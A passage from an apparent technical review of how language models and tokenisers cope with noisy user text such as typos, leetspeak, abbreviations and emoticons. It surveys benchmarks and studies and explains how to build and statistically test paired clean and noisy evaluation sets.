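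Altıntaş and colleagues link good results on emoji to having them in the vocabulary. The five tokenisers that represent the Japanese flag as two symbols from their vocabularies had an average drop of 0.20, and the two that replace it with an "unknown" token averaged 0.31. But GPT-2 and Tekken, which have both symbols in their vocabularies, did no better than Llama-3.2, which breaks the flag into bytes. The results have no separate category for emoticons such as ":)" or for leetspeak.

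These figures are rough. The 1,180 English questions cover 42 types, or about 28 per type, so one question changes a model's accuracy on a type by about 0.036. A difference of 0.05 between two tokenisers may reflect only one or two questions.

Splitting words into more tokens doesn't explain every error either. When the researchers changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, six of the 14 models answered wrongly, although both spellings are single tokens.

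### Does a larger model cope better?

The researchers trained the Llama-3.2 version at three sizes. The average drop was 0.26 with 300 million parameters, 0.26 with 1 billion and 0.22 with 7 billion, and they conclude that the tokeniser matters more than size. But larger models did clearly better on the kinds of change most relevant to ordinary messages. The drop fell from 0.20 to 0.15 to 0.09 on English noise, and from 0.14 to 0.12 to 0.05 on English spelling and grammar. The average stayed high because results on Unicode styling did not improve.

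The existing model Qwen3-8B has the same tokeniser as the suite's Qwen-3 model, but its average drop was 0.11 instead of 0.26. That difference is larger than the spread across the 14 tokenisers, whose average drops ranged from 0.17 to 0.27. The two models differ in size, design and training text, so the comparison can't show which of these helped, but a better tokeniser is clearly not the only way to reduce the drop.

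The test uses base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant, and its questions are all short and easy, with fixed answers. So it can't show whether an assistant misreads an abbreviation in a long request. The tokenisers also differ in several ways at once, so it is rarely clear from the results which design choice made the difference.

### Respelled words and new words

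Further training on noisy text might teach a model to cope with unfamiliar tokens. In *We're Calling an Intervention*, Srivastava and Chiang (2024) tested when this works. They altered Wikipedia sentences in nine ways and trained BERT on 264, 2,641 or 26,415 of them. They then had it predict one hidden word in each of 931 altered test sentences. The table shows the percentage of hidden tokens it got right for each training set size. Without further training, BERT scored 58.8% on unaltered text.

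| Alteration | Example of the resulting tokens | None | 264 | 2,641 | 26,415 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap similar consonants, such as "b" and "p" | boots → p, ood, z | 2.6 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Replace each letter with the next in the alphabet | boots → c, pp, ut | 2.3 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| Keep the spelling but drop half the vocabulary at random | boots → boot, s | 7.0 | 9.0 | 12.7 | 11.6 |
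| Keep the spelling but make each letter a token | boots → b, o, o, t, s | 5.4 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 26.5 |
| Convert words to Pig Latin | boots → o, ots, bay | 9.3 | 15.3 | 14.8 | 23.1 |
| Remove grammatical endings | boots → boot | 1.5 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Exchange prefixes and suffixes | nonsense → a, bs, ense | 0.1 | 0.3 | 14.5 | 35.7 |
| Use a more specific word | boot → bus, kin (buskin) | 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 29.6 |
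| Use a word with the opposite meaning | not given | 0.2 | 2.6 | 19.1 | 29.6 |

The first two alterations change the letters inside words, while the last three change the meaning of words or parts of words. Increasing the data from 2,641 to 26,415 sentences raised scores by only 3.5 and 0.8 points for the first two, but by between 10.5 and 21.2 points for the last three.

Srivastava and Chiang attribute the difference to what the model has to learn. A person could pick up the simple consonant-swapping rule from a few examples, but BERT receives tokens, not letters. It must learn that "p", "ood" and "z" together mean the same as the single token "boots", which helps little with "poogz" for "books" because that word splits into different pieces. The short pieces also occur in many unrelated words, so each one is weak evidence of the meaning. "Buskin", by contrast, always splits into the same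 two tokens and appears where "boot" used to, so BERT can learn it from context like any other new word.

This suggests that common noisy forms are much easier to learn than rare ones. People type "gr8" so often that a model can learn its tokens as if it were a new word, but it can't do this with a spelling that someone invents on the spot. The experiment did not test this directly, because it altered text by rule instead of using forms that people had typed.

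The results come from single training runs, so chance may explain small differences, such as the fall from 32.3% to 28.9% for grammatical endings when the training set grew tenfold. BERT is also far smaller than current language models. The researchers chose it partly for that reason, since a large model's training data may already include similar alterations, and its score would then not show how well it adapts.

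### Models that work on bytes

A model can avoid these cuts by reading bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of using a learned vocabulary. An English letter takes one byte, and most emoji take at least four. ByT5's vocabulary has only 259 entries, enough for the 256 possible bytes and a few special symbols. Changing "doctor" to "doctro" then only swaps the last two of the word's six byte tokens.

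Splitting text into bytes, as ByT5 does, produces longer sequences, which need more computation and fill a model's maximum input length sooner. ByT5 uses an average of 4.40 tokens per English word, according to Altıntaş and colleagues, while the other 13 tokenisers use between 1.14 and 1.75. For Farsi, whose letters take two bytes each, it uses 7.72. Training on about 100 billion tokens covered 100 GB of text with the ByT5 tokeniser and 467 GB with GPT-4o's.

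Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, describe a model called BLT that works on bytes but groups them to save computation:

1. A small language model estimates how hard each byte is to predict. The measure is entropy, H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), where p(v) is the probability the model gives to each possible next byte v.
2. A new group, called a patch, begins where the entropy passes a threshold or rises sharply.
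3. A small encoder turns the bytes of each patch into one vector.
4. The main model, which does most of the computation, takes one step per patch.
5. A small decoder turns the result back into bytes.

In an answer to "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the "M" of "Mozart" is hard to predict, but the letters after it are easy and can share a patch. An odd spelling such as "R34D1NG" is hard to predict throughout, so it would probably form several short patches and get more computation than "reading".

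Pagnoni and colleagues tested a version with 8 billion parameters on noisy text. Its patches average about 4.5 bytes, close to the 4.4-byte average for Llama 3 tokens. They compared it with a model that used Llama 3's tokeniser and the same amount of training computation, and with Llama 3.1, which had about 16 times as much training data. The test was HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. The table gives accuracy in percent.

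| Text | Llama 3 tokeniser | Llama 3.1 | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 76.5 | 77.3 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| Repeated characters | 57.0 | 61.5 | 66.6 |
| Dropped characters | 53.8 | 57.3 | 58.2 |

These results cover text in all capitals and in random capitals, but not all-lowercase text, which is probably more common in chat. BLT's score fell by 3.3 points with all capitals and by 14.9 with random capitals. People often type whole messages in capitals but rarely mix them at random, so the random test probably overstates how much casing matters in practice.

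BLT clearly beat the model trained with equal computation. It also beat Llama 3.1 on four of the five kinds of noise, but by less than a point on three of them. On the fifth, called AntSpeak, Llama 3.1 led by 61.3 to 57.9. The paper gives both models an average noise score of 64.3, although BLT's five scores average 65.1. More training data can therefore make up for most of what a tokeniser loses on noisy text, at least on this test.

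It did not do so for tasks about the letters themselves. On a spelling task, BLT scored 99.9% and the model with Llama 3's tokeniser scored 1.1%. BLT scored only 13.0% on converting spelling to sounds, against 18.9% for Llama 3.1. This is a different skill, because access to the characters in "gr8" doesn't give a model the pronunciation of the 8.

Altıntaş and colleagues also ran a smaller BLT, with 1 billion parameters, on their own test. Its average drop was 0.21, the same as Llama-3.2-1B's, and on English noise BLT dropped by 0.06 and Llama by 0.08. Bolmo, another model that groups bytes, did worse on English noise, with drops of 0.23 for its 1-billion-parameter version and 0.11 for the 7-billion one. The researchers suggest that such models still learn from their training data where to split text, so unfamiliar spellings may cause them some of the same problems. A team considering a different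 model should therefore test it on its own users' messages, even if the model works on bytes.

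## Building a test set, and what misspelling benchmarks leave out

A team that knows which kinds of noise its users type can test whether its system handles them. A common shortcut is to use a program to misspell some of the words in questions with known answers, then measure how far the score falls. This works for typing slips, but it leaves out most of the forms in "OMG gr8 game n00b, im comin 2moro :) pls dont b L8".

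### How researchers make misspelling benchmarks

A program can generate misspellings by editing letters at random, replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, or inserting errors from a list of ones people have made. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017, dated 2018 by Sperduti and Moreo), Belinkov and Bisk used all three methods to test translation into English. They took TED talks in French, German and Czech and made five noisy versions of each.

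| Version | What the program did to each word | Result for "noise" |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Swapped two neighbouring letters, leaving the first and last in place | nosie |
| Middle random | Shuffled every letter except the first and last | nisoe |
| Fully random | Shuffled every letter | iones |
| Keyboard | Replaced one letter with a neighbouring key | noide |
| Real errors | Replaced the word with a listed error, if it had one | Depends on the list |

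The French errors came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, the German ones from Wikipedia and language learners, and the Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers. The lists covered 41% of the words in the French test text, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech, and the program replaced every word it could. The result was much noisier than most real messages, whereas annotators replaced about 9% of the words in LexNorm2015. Belinkov and Bisk call this version natural noise, although it belongs to Sperduti and Moreo's hybrid category.

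The next table gives results for a French translation model that reads words letter by letter. The scores are in BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| Training text | Clean test | Swap | Keyboard | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 10.52 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Fully random and keyboard noise | 39.23 | 38.85 | 38.22 | 18.71 |
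| Real errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| All three kinds of noise | 36.97 | 36.92 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

The model in the second row would score almost as well on a test made of swapped letters and keyboard slips as on clean text, but on real errors it did barely better than the model trained without noise.

To find out why, Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors by hand. About 34% followed the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% left out letters, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". None of their four synthetic methods deletes letters or considers sound. Forty examples are too few for exact percentages, but they show what kind of error these methods missed.

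In a later paper, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), training with synthetic noise did help a model cope with real misspellings, especially when the text contained many of them. The choice of synthetic noise may explain why the two papers' results differ. Both papers took their real errors from lists of misspellings, so neither shows whether training on random edits helps with "gr8" or "lol".

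### A current benchmark of typing errors

Newer programs imitate typing more closely. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, describe MULTYPO, which uses the keyboard layouts of twelve languages. It adds errors to a text in five steps:

1. It multiplies the number of words by the chosen error rate and rounds the result. At a rate of 10%, a twelve-word message gets one error.
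2. It chooses a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. In "see you tomorrow", the chance is about 45% for "tomorrow" and 28% for each of the other words.
3. It chooses a position in the word, favouring the middle and the end, where people make more mistakes.
4. It replaces the letter with a neighbouring key, adds a character, deletes one, or swaps two neighbouring letters. It swaps letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them.
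5. It halves the word's weight, so that the next error will probably fall elsewhere, and repeats the process until it has added enough errors.

At least 15 people per language judged whether the errors in 30 sentences looked natural. Half the sentences came from MULTYPO and half from a program that made the same four edits without regard to the keyboard. In English, people accepted an average of 10.0 of the 15 MULTYPO sentences and 4.8 of the others. In the results table, MULTYPO did better in all of the twelve languages except Arabic. The sentences had error rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, and a sentence with a 70% error rate would look odd however realistic each error was.

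Zhao and colleagues also found that the more natural errors did less harm to the performance of the language models they tested. They suggest that the models' training data already contained similar errors. A benchmark built from purely random edits may therefore exaggerate the effect of typos.

MULTYPO skips any word that contains a digit or a number word, so that a changed quantity can't cause a wrong answer to an arithmetic question. This is sensible for a test of typing errors, but the program would also skip "gr8" and "2moro" if they were already in the text.

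### What a few edits can reach

The next table compares ten noisy forms with their standard forms, after converting both to small letters.

| Noisy form | Standard form | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| COOL | cool | 0 |
| bidge | bridge | 1 |
| im | I'm | 1 |
| pple | people | 2 |
| sooo | so | 2 |
| gr8 | great | 3 |
| R34D1NG | reading | 3 |
| smth | something | 5 |
| b4 | before | 5 |
| lol | laughing out loud | 14 |

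A program that makes one edit per word can produce only two of the ten, "bidge" and "im". If it works on lower-case text, it can't produce "COOL", which differs from "cool" only in its capitals.

Allowing more random edits doesn't solve the problem. Even a program restricted to replacing exactly three letters of "reading" with random digits would produce "r34d1ng" only about once in 35,000 attempts, because there are 35 ways to choose the positions and 1,000 ways to choose the digits. Nearly all the other results, such as "7ea5i2g", are strings that nobody would type. Random edits aren't based on the look, sound or convention that makes the real forms readable.

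Emoticons have no standard form for a program to alter. A tester can instead add one to a clean message, but in a sentiment test this may change the correct label.

### Collecting real messages

The most direct way to fill the gap is to collect noisy text that people have written. *MTNT* (Michel and Neubig, 2018) did this for translation between English and French and between English and Japanese. It started with Reddit comments and removed those that contained links, came from bots or were in the wrong language. It then selected comments that differed from the kind of clean text developers use to train translation systems. An English or French comment had to contain at least one word missing from the clean text. In all three languages, a simple language model had to assign at least one line of the comment a lower probability than 99% of the clean sentences.

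After discarding the most extreme comments, they chose 15,000 per language at random and paid professionals to translate them. They then checked the translations by hand and kept about 1,000 sentence pairs for testing in each direction. The English part has 2.18 spelling errors per 100 words, ten times the rate in a standard news test set from 2014, and 0.29 emoji per 100 words, while the news test set has none. It also contains "tbh" (to be honest), "smh" (shaking my head), masked swear words and switches between languages, none of which a misspelling program would generate.

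A set like this captures combinations of noise that nobody thought to program, but it has three drawbacks for a team testing a chat assistant:

- It is not a sample of ordinary traffic, because Michel and Neubig selected comments for being noisy. They also ignored capitals when they searched, so a comment with unusual casing and no other noise had no special chance of selection.
- It has no clean version of each comment. If a system scores lower on Reddit comments than on news, the cause could be the noise, the subject matter or the informal grammar.
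- It ages. All the English comments date from three days in March 2018, so newer slang is missing.

A team can fix the second problem by asking annotators to write a clean version of each real message, so that the noise is natural and only the clean text is artificial. The annotators have to agree on what the writer meant, and messages that nobody can interpret will be dropped, which makes the test somewhat easier than real use.

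### Asking people to rewrite clean text

A tester can also give people a clean question and ask them to rewrite it as they would in a chat. Native speakers made the changed questions for *TokSuite* in a similar way. The original question already has a correct answer, so this often takes less work than finding answers for real messages. People can also produce "gr8", "idk" and "soooo" without any rules.

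The results depend on who does the rewriting. Someone who normally types full sentences may imitate a style they know only from films, and a writer who knows the purpose of the test may put noise in every word. Asking several regular users of the service, and giving each only a few questions, reduces both problems. Comparing the rewritten messages with real ones also helps. If "pls" appears in 5% of real messages and 60% of rewritten ones, the instructions need changing.

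### Generating noise by rule

Programs are much cheaper once someone has written them. Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021), in *NL-Augmenter*, present a collection of 117 ways to alter text, which researchers contributed as short pieces of code in return for being named as co-authors. Several cover noise that misspelling benchmarks leave out:

| Kind of noise | What the rule does | Example from the paper |
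|---|---|---|
| Abbreviations and shortenings | Looks up words and phrases in a slang dictionary | homework → hwk |
| Casing | Changes the case of random letters | fantasy → faNtasy |
| Sound | Replaces words with others that sound or look similar | tea → Tee |
| Leetspeak | Replaces letters with digits | served → serv3d |
| Emoticons | Converts emoji to keyboard characters, and the reverse | a smiling emoji → :) |

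The rules make it easy to produce thousands of pairs, but a rule for a category may not produce text that resembles what people type. People don't usually use capitals as in "faNtasy", for example. Dhole and colleagues acknowledge that their sound-based rule may choose words that people would not, and one of its examples turns "more" into "Morr".

The leetspeak rule has a similar problem. In the paper's example, "served as 33rd Premier of British Columbia" becomes "serv3d as 33rd Pr33i3r 0f 8ritis4 00lu36ia". The rule leaves real numbers unchanged, including "33rd" and the years 2000 and 2001 later in the sentence, but it puts words full of digits next to them. It also uses the same digit for different letters. The 3 stands for both "e" and "m" in "Pr33i3r", and the two zeros in "00lu36ia" stand for "C" and "o". A system that decodes the sentence by turning every 3 into "e" will change "33rd"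 to "eerd" and still fail to recover "Premier".

Rules that replace letter sequences can also get the sound wrong. The Python library niacin has a leetspeak table that turns "ate" into "8", "at" into "@", "you" into "u" and "o" into "0". It can't produce "gr8", because "great" contains "at" but not "ate". It would turn "water" into "w8r", although the "ate" in "water" doesn't sound like "eight". For common words, a list of forms copied from real messages is safer than a general rule.

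A tester should also check how many sentences a rule changes. Dhole and colleagues report this share alongside the change in score. One alteration affected only 1% of the sentences in a sentiment test, so the unchanged score is almost no evidence of how the model handles the altered sentences. If a rule changes 20% of the sentences and overall accuracy falls by 5 points, accuracy on the changed sentences has fallen by 25 points.

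### Generating noise from error statistics

*Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) estimates the amount of noise from texts that annotators had corrected, rather than choosing it by hand. Its program, KaziText, measures how often people make eight kinds of error: accents, casing, spelling, word beginnings and endings, punctuation, spacing, word order, and other common substitutions. It stores the rates for each group of writers in a profile. A tester can then generate errors typical of, say, Czech schoolchildren or adults learning English, and scale the total amount up or down.

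The program also measures how much the error rate varies between sentences, so some generated sentences stay clean while others contain many errors, as in real text.

All the English profiles come from texts by students and language learners, whose errors affect between 4.7% and 11.7% of words. One Czech profile comes from web discussions, where the rate is 15.6%, compared with 5.8% in essays by Czech pupils. None of the eight error types is specific to leetspeak, phrasal abbreviations or emoticons. The last type copies substitutions from the corrected texts, so it could reproduce "idk" from annotated chat messages, but school essays are unlikely to contain it.

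Náplava and colleagues found that the amount of noise mattered far more than the mix of error types. Performance fell roughly in a straight line as the share of changed words rose to 30%, at similar rates for different groups of writers. If this held for all natural noise, a team could use any convenient kind as long as it got the amount right.

That is probably too optimistic. The groups differed in their shares of the same eight errors, most of which leave the word easy to recognise, so the experiment did not compare a missing letter with leetspeak such as "R34D1NG". Even among these eight, some errors mattered more for certain tasks. Casing was crucial for finding names, and removing all the accents from informal Czech text lowered translation scores by about 10 BLEU points. In *TokSuite*, too, abbreviations did much more harm than lower-case text. The finding justifies controlling the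 amount of noise carefully, but not ignoring the categories.

### Putting a test set together

No single method is enough, so a practical test set combines generated or rewritten pairs with a smaller number of real messages. The categories should have the same weight in the final score as they have in the team's own traffic, which the team can measure by the counting method described earlier. Suppose it finds these shares among its noisy messages and then measures how far accuracy falls for each category:

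| Category | Share of noisy messages | Fall in accuracy | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortenings | 50% | 2 points | 1.0 |
| Phonetic spellings | 30% | 6 points | 1.8 |
| Phrasal abbreviations | 18% | 5 points | 0.9 |
| Leetspeak | 2% | 30 points | 0.6 |

The weighted average loss is 4.3 points. With equal weights for every category, it would be 10.8 points, mostly because of a kind of noise that users rarely type. If 40% of messages contain noise, the expected loss across all messages is about 1.7 points.

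If leetspeak made up only 2% of a 500-pair test set, there would be ten leetspeak pairs, too few to show anything. It is better to test perhaps 100 or 200 pairs in each category, report the results separately and apply the weights afterwards. A moderation team may care about the 30-point fall even if leetspeak is rare.

The amount of noise in each message should also match real use. If most noisy messages contain one or two noisy words, a test that changes 40% of the words measures performance under stress rather than in ordinary use. Testing at several noise levels measures both. The team should count the words that actually changed, because a program often changes fewer than its setting specifies. For example, if the substitution list covers 40% of the words, a setting of 50% changes only about 20% of them. The 2019 translation paper reports the setting and the actual rate separately for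 this reason.

Testing one kind of noise at a time helps locate a problem, but people often combine several in the same message. A simple way to imitate this is to choose a real message at random, note its kinds of noise and apply them to a clean question. If the real message has no capitals, one missing apostrophe and one abbreviation, the test question gets those three changes. Substitutions should also be consistent within a message, since someone who types "u" for "you" at the beginning will probably do so at the end.

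The order of the changes also matters, because a program that lower-cases the text last will undo any capitals it added for emphasis.

### Checking that the right answer has not changed

A noisy question is useful only if the original answer is still correct. Noise can make a question ambiguous, as with "take 2 4 pain" or the abbreviation "MH", which Dhole and colleagues note can mean Maharashtra in India or County Meath in Ireland. A system that then gives a different answer is not necessarily wrong.

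The team can prevent many of these problems by leaving numbers, names, code and quoted text unchanged. It should also leave the system's instructions unchanged unless it wants to test those too. Zhao and colleagues added errors to the questions but not to the task instructions, so errors in the instructions could not cause a model to give the wrong kind of answer.

*Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (Seth, Stureborg and colleagues, 2023) points out that a test is fair only if people can still read the altered text, yet researchers usually rely on intuition about how much they can change. Few check readability even as much as Belinkov and Bisk, who asked a native German speaker unfamiliar with the well-known text about scrambled letters to translate a scrambled version of it. The speaker had no trouble, but one reader and one sentence are weak evidence for a whole test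 set.

A better check is to show two or three people only the noisy version and ask them to write it out in standard English. They must not see the clean version first, because "00lu36ia" is much easier to read for someone who already knows it means "Columbia". If they can't recover the original meaning, the team should remove the pair or move it to a separate set of ambiguous messages, for which the best response may be to ask what the user meant.

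Emoticons, capitals and repeated letters need an extra check when the task involves tone. The annotators should judge the sentiment of each version separately. If the two versions get different labels, the pair can be used to test whether the system detects the change, but not whether its answer stays the same.

### Keeping real messages aside

Before writing rules or adjusting prompts, the team should set aside a few hundred real messages and use them only for the final test. Otherwise it may tune the system to its own list of noisy forms and mistake this for general improvement. Náplava and colleagues took a similar precaution with generated noise by estimating separate noise profiles for training and testing.

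Messages should be split by user so that one person's habits don't appear in both parts. Taking the final messages from a later month also tests how well the system handles forms that have appeared since the team built its lists. Annotators need to remove personal details from each message and supply a clean version and a correct answer.

Real messages can also be used to check the noise generator. If accuracy falls by 2 points on generated noise and by 8 points on real noise, the generator is missing something important, and the messages the model gets wrong will often show what it is.

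### A worked paired test

A paired test gives the system the clean and noisy versions of the same question and compares the two outputs. Suppose a team does this with 500 questions and gets these results:

| | Right when noisy | Wrong when noisy |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when clean** | 360 | 40 |
| **Wrong when clean** | 15 | 85 |

The system is right on 400 of the clean questions (80%) and 375 of the noisy ones (75%), a fall of 5 points. But the noise changed the result for 55 questions (11%). 40 answers went from right to wrong, and 15 went from wrong to right, perhaps by luck. Reporting only the fall would hide how many results changed. If 40 had changed in each direction, accuracy would have stayed the same while 80 users out of 500 got a different result. Dhole and colleagues report only net changes in score, so their figures can't show how many individual results changed.

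McNemar's test estimates whether the fall could be chance. It ignores the 445 questions with the same result in both versions and asks whether the other 55 are split more unevenly than coin tosses would be:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 11.4

b is the number of questions answered correctly only when clean, and c is the number answered correctly only when noisy. If noise were equally likely to help or to harm, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time and one of 11.4 or more less than 0.1% of the time. The fall is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval for the fall runs from about 2.1 to 7.9 points.

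The pairing makes the test more sensitive because some questions are harder than others, and comparing the clean and noisy versions of each question removes that variation. If the team had used 500 clean questions and 500 different noisy ones and got the same two accuracies, the interval would run from about −0.2 to 10.2 points, and the team could not rule out that noise made no difference.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent. Five noisy versions of each of 100 questions are not equivalent to 500 questions, because a hard question will probably fail in several versions. When fewer than about 25 results change, as may happen in small categories, the team should use the exact binomial version of the test. Even if every change is for the worse, at least six results must change before that version gives a probability below 5%.

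Language models often give different answers to the same question, so some of the 55 changes might have happened without any noise. To measure this, the team can run the clean questions twice. If 20 results change between the two clean runs, noise is not responsible for all 55. The person or model marking the answers should see the clean question both times and not know which version produced each answer. Otherwise a marker that misreads "b4" could count a correct answer as wrong.

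## How far noise changes what language models answer

The same noise can ruin a model's performance on one task while barely affecting it on another. An early example comes from dialogue systems, programs that carry out requests such as finding a flight or playing a song.

### Requests to dialogue systems in 2021

A dialogue system must recognise the user's intent and label the slots, which are the words that supply the details. In "Play a song by Bob Dylan", the intent is to play music and the artist's name is a slot. *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise* (Krone, Sengupta and Mansour, 2021) measured how six kinds of noise affected a BERT model trained for both tasks. It used two public datasets, ATIS (requests about flights) and Snips (commands to a voice assistant).

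Annotators wrote the abbreviations, synonyms, paraphrases and changed word forms, and kept the slot words as they were. A program produced the capitals and inserted misspellings from a list of errors people had made. The researchers then retrained the model on computer-generated noise of each kind. Each cell below gives the score on clean requests, on noisy requests, and on noisy requests after this training. Intent scores are accuracy in percent, and slot scores are F1.

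| Noise | Intents, ATIS | Slots, ATIS | Intents, Snips | Slots, Snips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 98.8 / 73.1 / 98.1 | 95.6 / 16.2 / 94.9 | 99.0 / 23.3 / 98.8 | 96.3 / 5.0 / 90.0 |
| Abbreviations | 96.0 / 86.5 / 88.9 | 91.9 / 75.9 / 89.1 | 97.9 / 96.9 / 98.3 | 95.8 / 85.2 / 94.8 |
| Misspellings | 98.8 / 97.3 / 97.8 | 95.6 / 87.0 / 94.3 | 99.0 / 98.7 / 98.8 | 96.3 / 91.2 / 95.3 |
| Changed word forms | 98.0 / 97.1 / 95.9 | 92.3 / 93.5 / 94.1 | 98.0 / 96.9 / 98.3 | 95.8 / 85.2 / 88.8 |
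| Synonyms | 96.9 / 57.6 / 90.4 | 89.0 / 86.6 / 90.2 | 98.8 / 98.3 / 98.7 | 95.2 / 94.8 / 96.4 |
| Paraphrases | 97.1 / 90.9 / 90.5 | 88.3 / 86.7 / 86.8 | 98.8 / 98.5 / 98.8 | 95.5 / 93.7 / 94.4 |

Noise lowered scores by an average of 13.5 points on intents and 18.9 on slots, and training recovered 11.5 and 17.3 of those points. But capitals account for about 63% of the loss on intents and 75% on slots. Without capitals, the average losses would be 6.1 and 5.6 points.

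BERT did so badly on capitals because its tokeniser breaks an unfamiliar word such as "WOULD" into "W", "O", "U" and "LD", and the model had not learned to connect these pieces with intents or slots. Putting half the training words in capitals almost solved the problem.

Abbreviations lowered scores more than misspellings did on both Snips and ATIS. Training brought the Snips scores back to about their clean level but left ATIS intent accuracy about 7 points below its clean level. Krone and colleagues found that their generated training text contained 74% of the abbreviations in the Snips test but only 40% of those in ATIS, where annotators used travel terms such as "tix" for "tickets". The abbreviation tests have only 99 and 98 requests, so one request changes intent accuracy by about a point. Without the training, the Snips scores for abbreviations and for changed word forms are almost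 identical, which could be a copying mistake.

Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021) added punctuation as a seventh kind of noise in a later version of the study, *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, and trained one model on a mixture of all seven. This raised scores on noisy text by an average of 10.8 points for intents and 15 for slots. Training on one kind of noise also helped with others. Training on generated misspellings alone raised the slot score on abbreviated ATIS requests from 78.0 to 87.8, while training on abbreviations raised it to 90.8. Misspellings may therefore be useful for training, even though a test built from them would miss the problem with abbreviations.

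The test requests are available from Amazon Science's *Real World Noise Benchmarks for Natural Language Understanding* under a licence for non-commercial use.

### Language models as judges of bias

Researchers increasingly use language models to judge whether a text favours a stereotype. The September 2026 study *When Noise Fabricates Bias* tested whether noise in the text changes these verdicts. It had four main steps:

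1. The researchers wrote 42 questions about seven kinds of stereotype. In one, two employees are working a double shift, one of them is exhausted by noon, and the question asks who lacked the stamina. The researchers chose 14 names from seven countries and used all 91 possible pairs with each question, which gave 3,822 items.
2. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a response to each item. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, classed half of the responses as neutral and the rest as favouring one of the two people.
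3. A program created noisy versions of every response under five conditions, each at five intensities.
4. Four language models judged whether each response supported the first person, the second person or neither.

A verdict counted as changed if it differed from the same judge's verdict on the clean response. The study therefore measures consistency, not whether the judges were right. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed at an intensity of 0.3, which the researchers call realistic.

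| Noise | Words altered | Gemma-4-12B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing punctuation, with some responses in small letters | 16% | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Informal spelling | 25% | 1.2 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 10.6 |
| Informal spelling with regional particles such as "lah" | 29% | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 12.0 |
| Typing errors | 27% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Informal spelling, typing errors and missing punctuation | 47% | 1.8 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 12.3 |

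Informal spelling changed about as many of each judge's verdicts as typing errors did. The program combined casing changes with missing punctuation, so the effect of casing alone is unknown.

A rule-based program produced the informal text. It always removed apostrophes from contractions. Depending on the intensity, it also replaced words from a list (such as "u" for "you" and "da" for "the"), repeated letters at random, and added "lol", "idk" or "tbh" to the end. At full intensity it produced "wee dont have anyy information abt da staminaa offf Debraaa Reeves". Few people would type "offf" for "of". The program also altered names, so a judge may have had trouble matching "Debraaa" to one of the two people. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate this difficulty from reasoning about stereotypes.

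Some of the changes in GPT-5.4's verdicts may be ordinary variation between runs. The researchers set the other three judges to give the same output for the same input, so any change in their verdicts came from the noise. They describe no such setting for GPT-5.4 and report no second run on the clean text. Ordinary variation would also explain why GPT-5.4's rate stayed between 1.7% and 2.1% whatever the noise.

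### Where the 120-fold figure comes from

Noise was much more likely to turn a neutral verdict into one for a particular person than to do the reverse. The researchers call the first change fabricated bias and the second erased bias. The table gives the number of each at the realistic intensity.

| Judge | Typing errors: fabricated | Typing errors: erased | All three combined: fabricated | All three combined: erased |
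|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 | 288 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 | 178 | 19 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 | 36 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 28 | 38 |

The "120-fold" figure in the abstract is Llama's 240 divided by 2, so it reflects the weakest judge's results on typing errors, not informal spelling. It is also unstable, because one more erased verdict would have reduced it to 80. For informal spelling, the four judges together fabricated bias 433 times and erased it 53 times, a ratio of about 8. For GPT-5.4, the difference between fabricated and erased verdicts could be due to chance under both conditions in the table.

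The asymmetry is well supported for the two weaker judges. Llama gave about 2,100 neutral verdicts and 1,700 others on the clean text, so similar numbers of verdicts could change in each direction. With all three kinds of noise, fabricated verdicts outnumbered erased ones in 41 of the 42 questions for Llama and 39 for Qwen3, so a few odd questions don't explain the result.

The researchers suggest that the judge must process the whole response to reach a neutral verdict, but can reach a verdict for one person from a single surviving fragment. They did not test this directly, and noise may instead have pushed Llama toward the option it already chose more often. On clean text, it chose the second person about twice as often as the first. Of its 288 fabricated verdicts with combined noise, 258 went to the second person, and 135 of the 183 verdicts that switched from one person to the other also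 moved to the second. Repeating the test with the names in the opposite order would help to separate the two explanations.

The word "bias" also needs care, because the researchers did not check whether the newly chosen person was the one the stereotype would suggest. This check is impossible for the questions about disability or age, because the names don't show which person is disabled or older. It is safest to say that noisy text made weaker judges choose a person where they had previously chosen no one.

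Fabricated verdicts were most common in questions about religion (102) and disability (101) and least common in questions about gender (39). But each category has only six questions, and Llama and Qwen3 account for 88% of the fabricated verdicts, so this ranking may not apply to other questions or stronger judges.

### Informal style compared with typing errors

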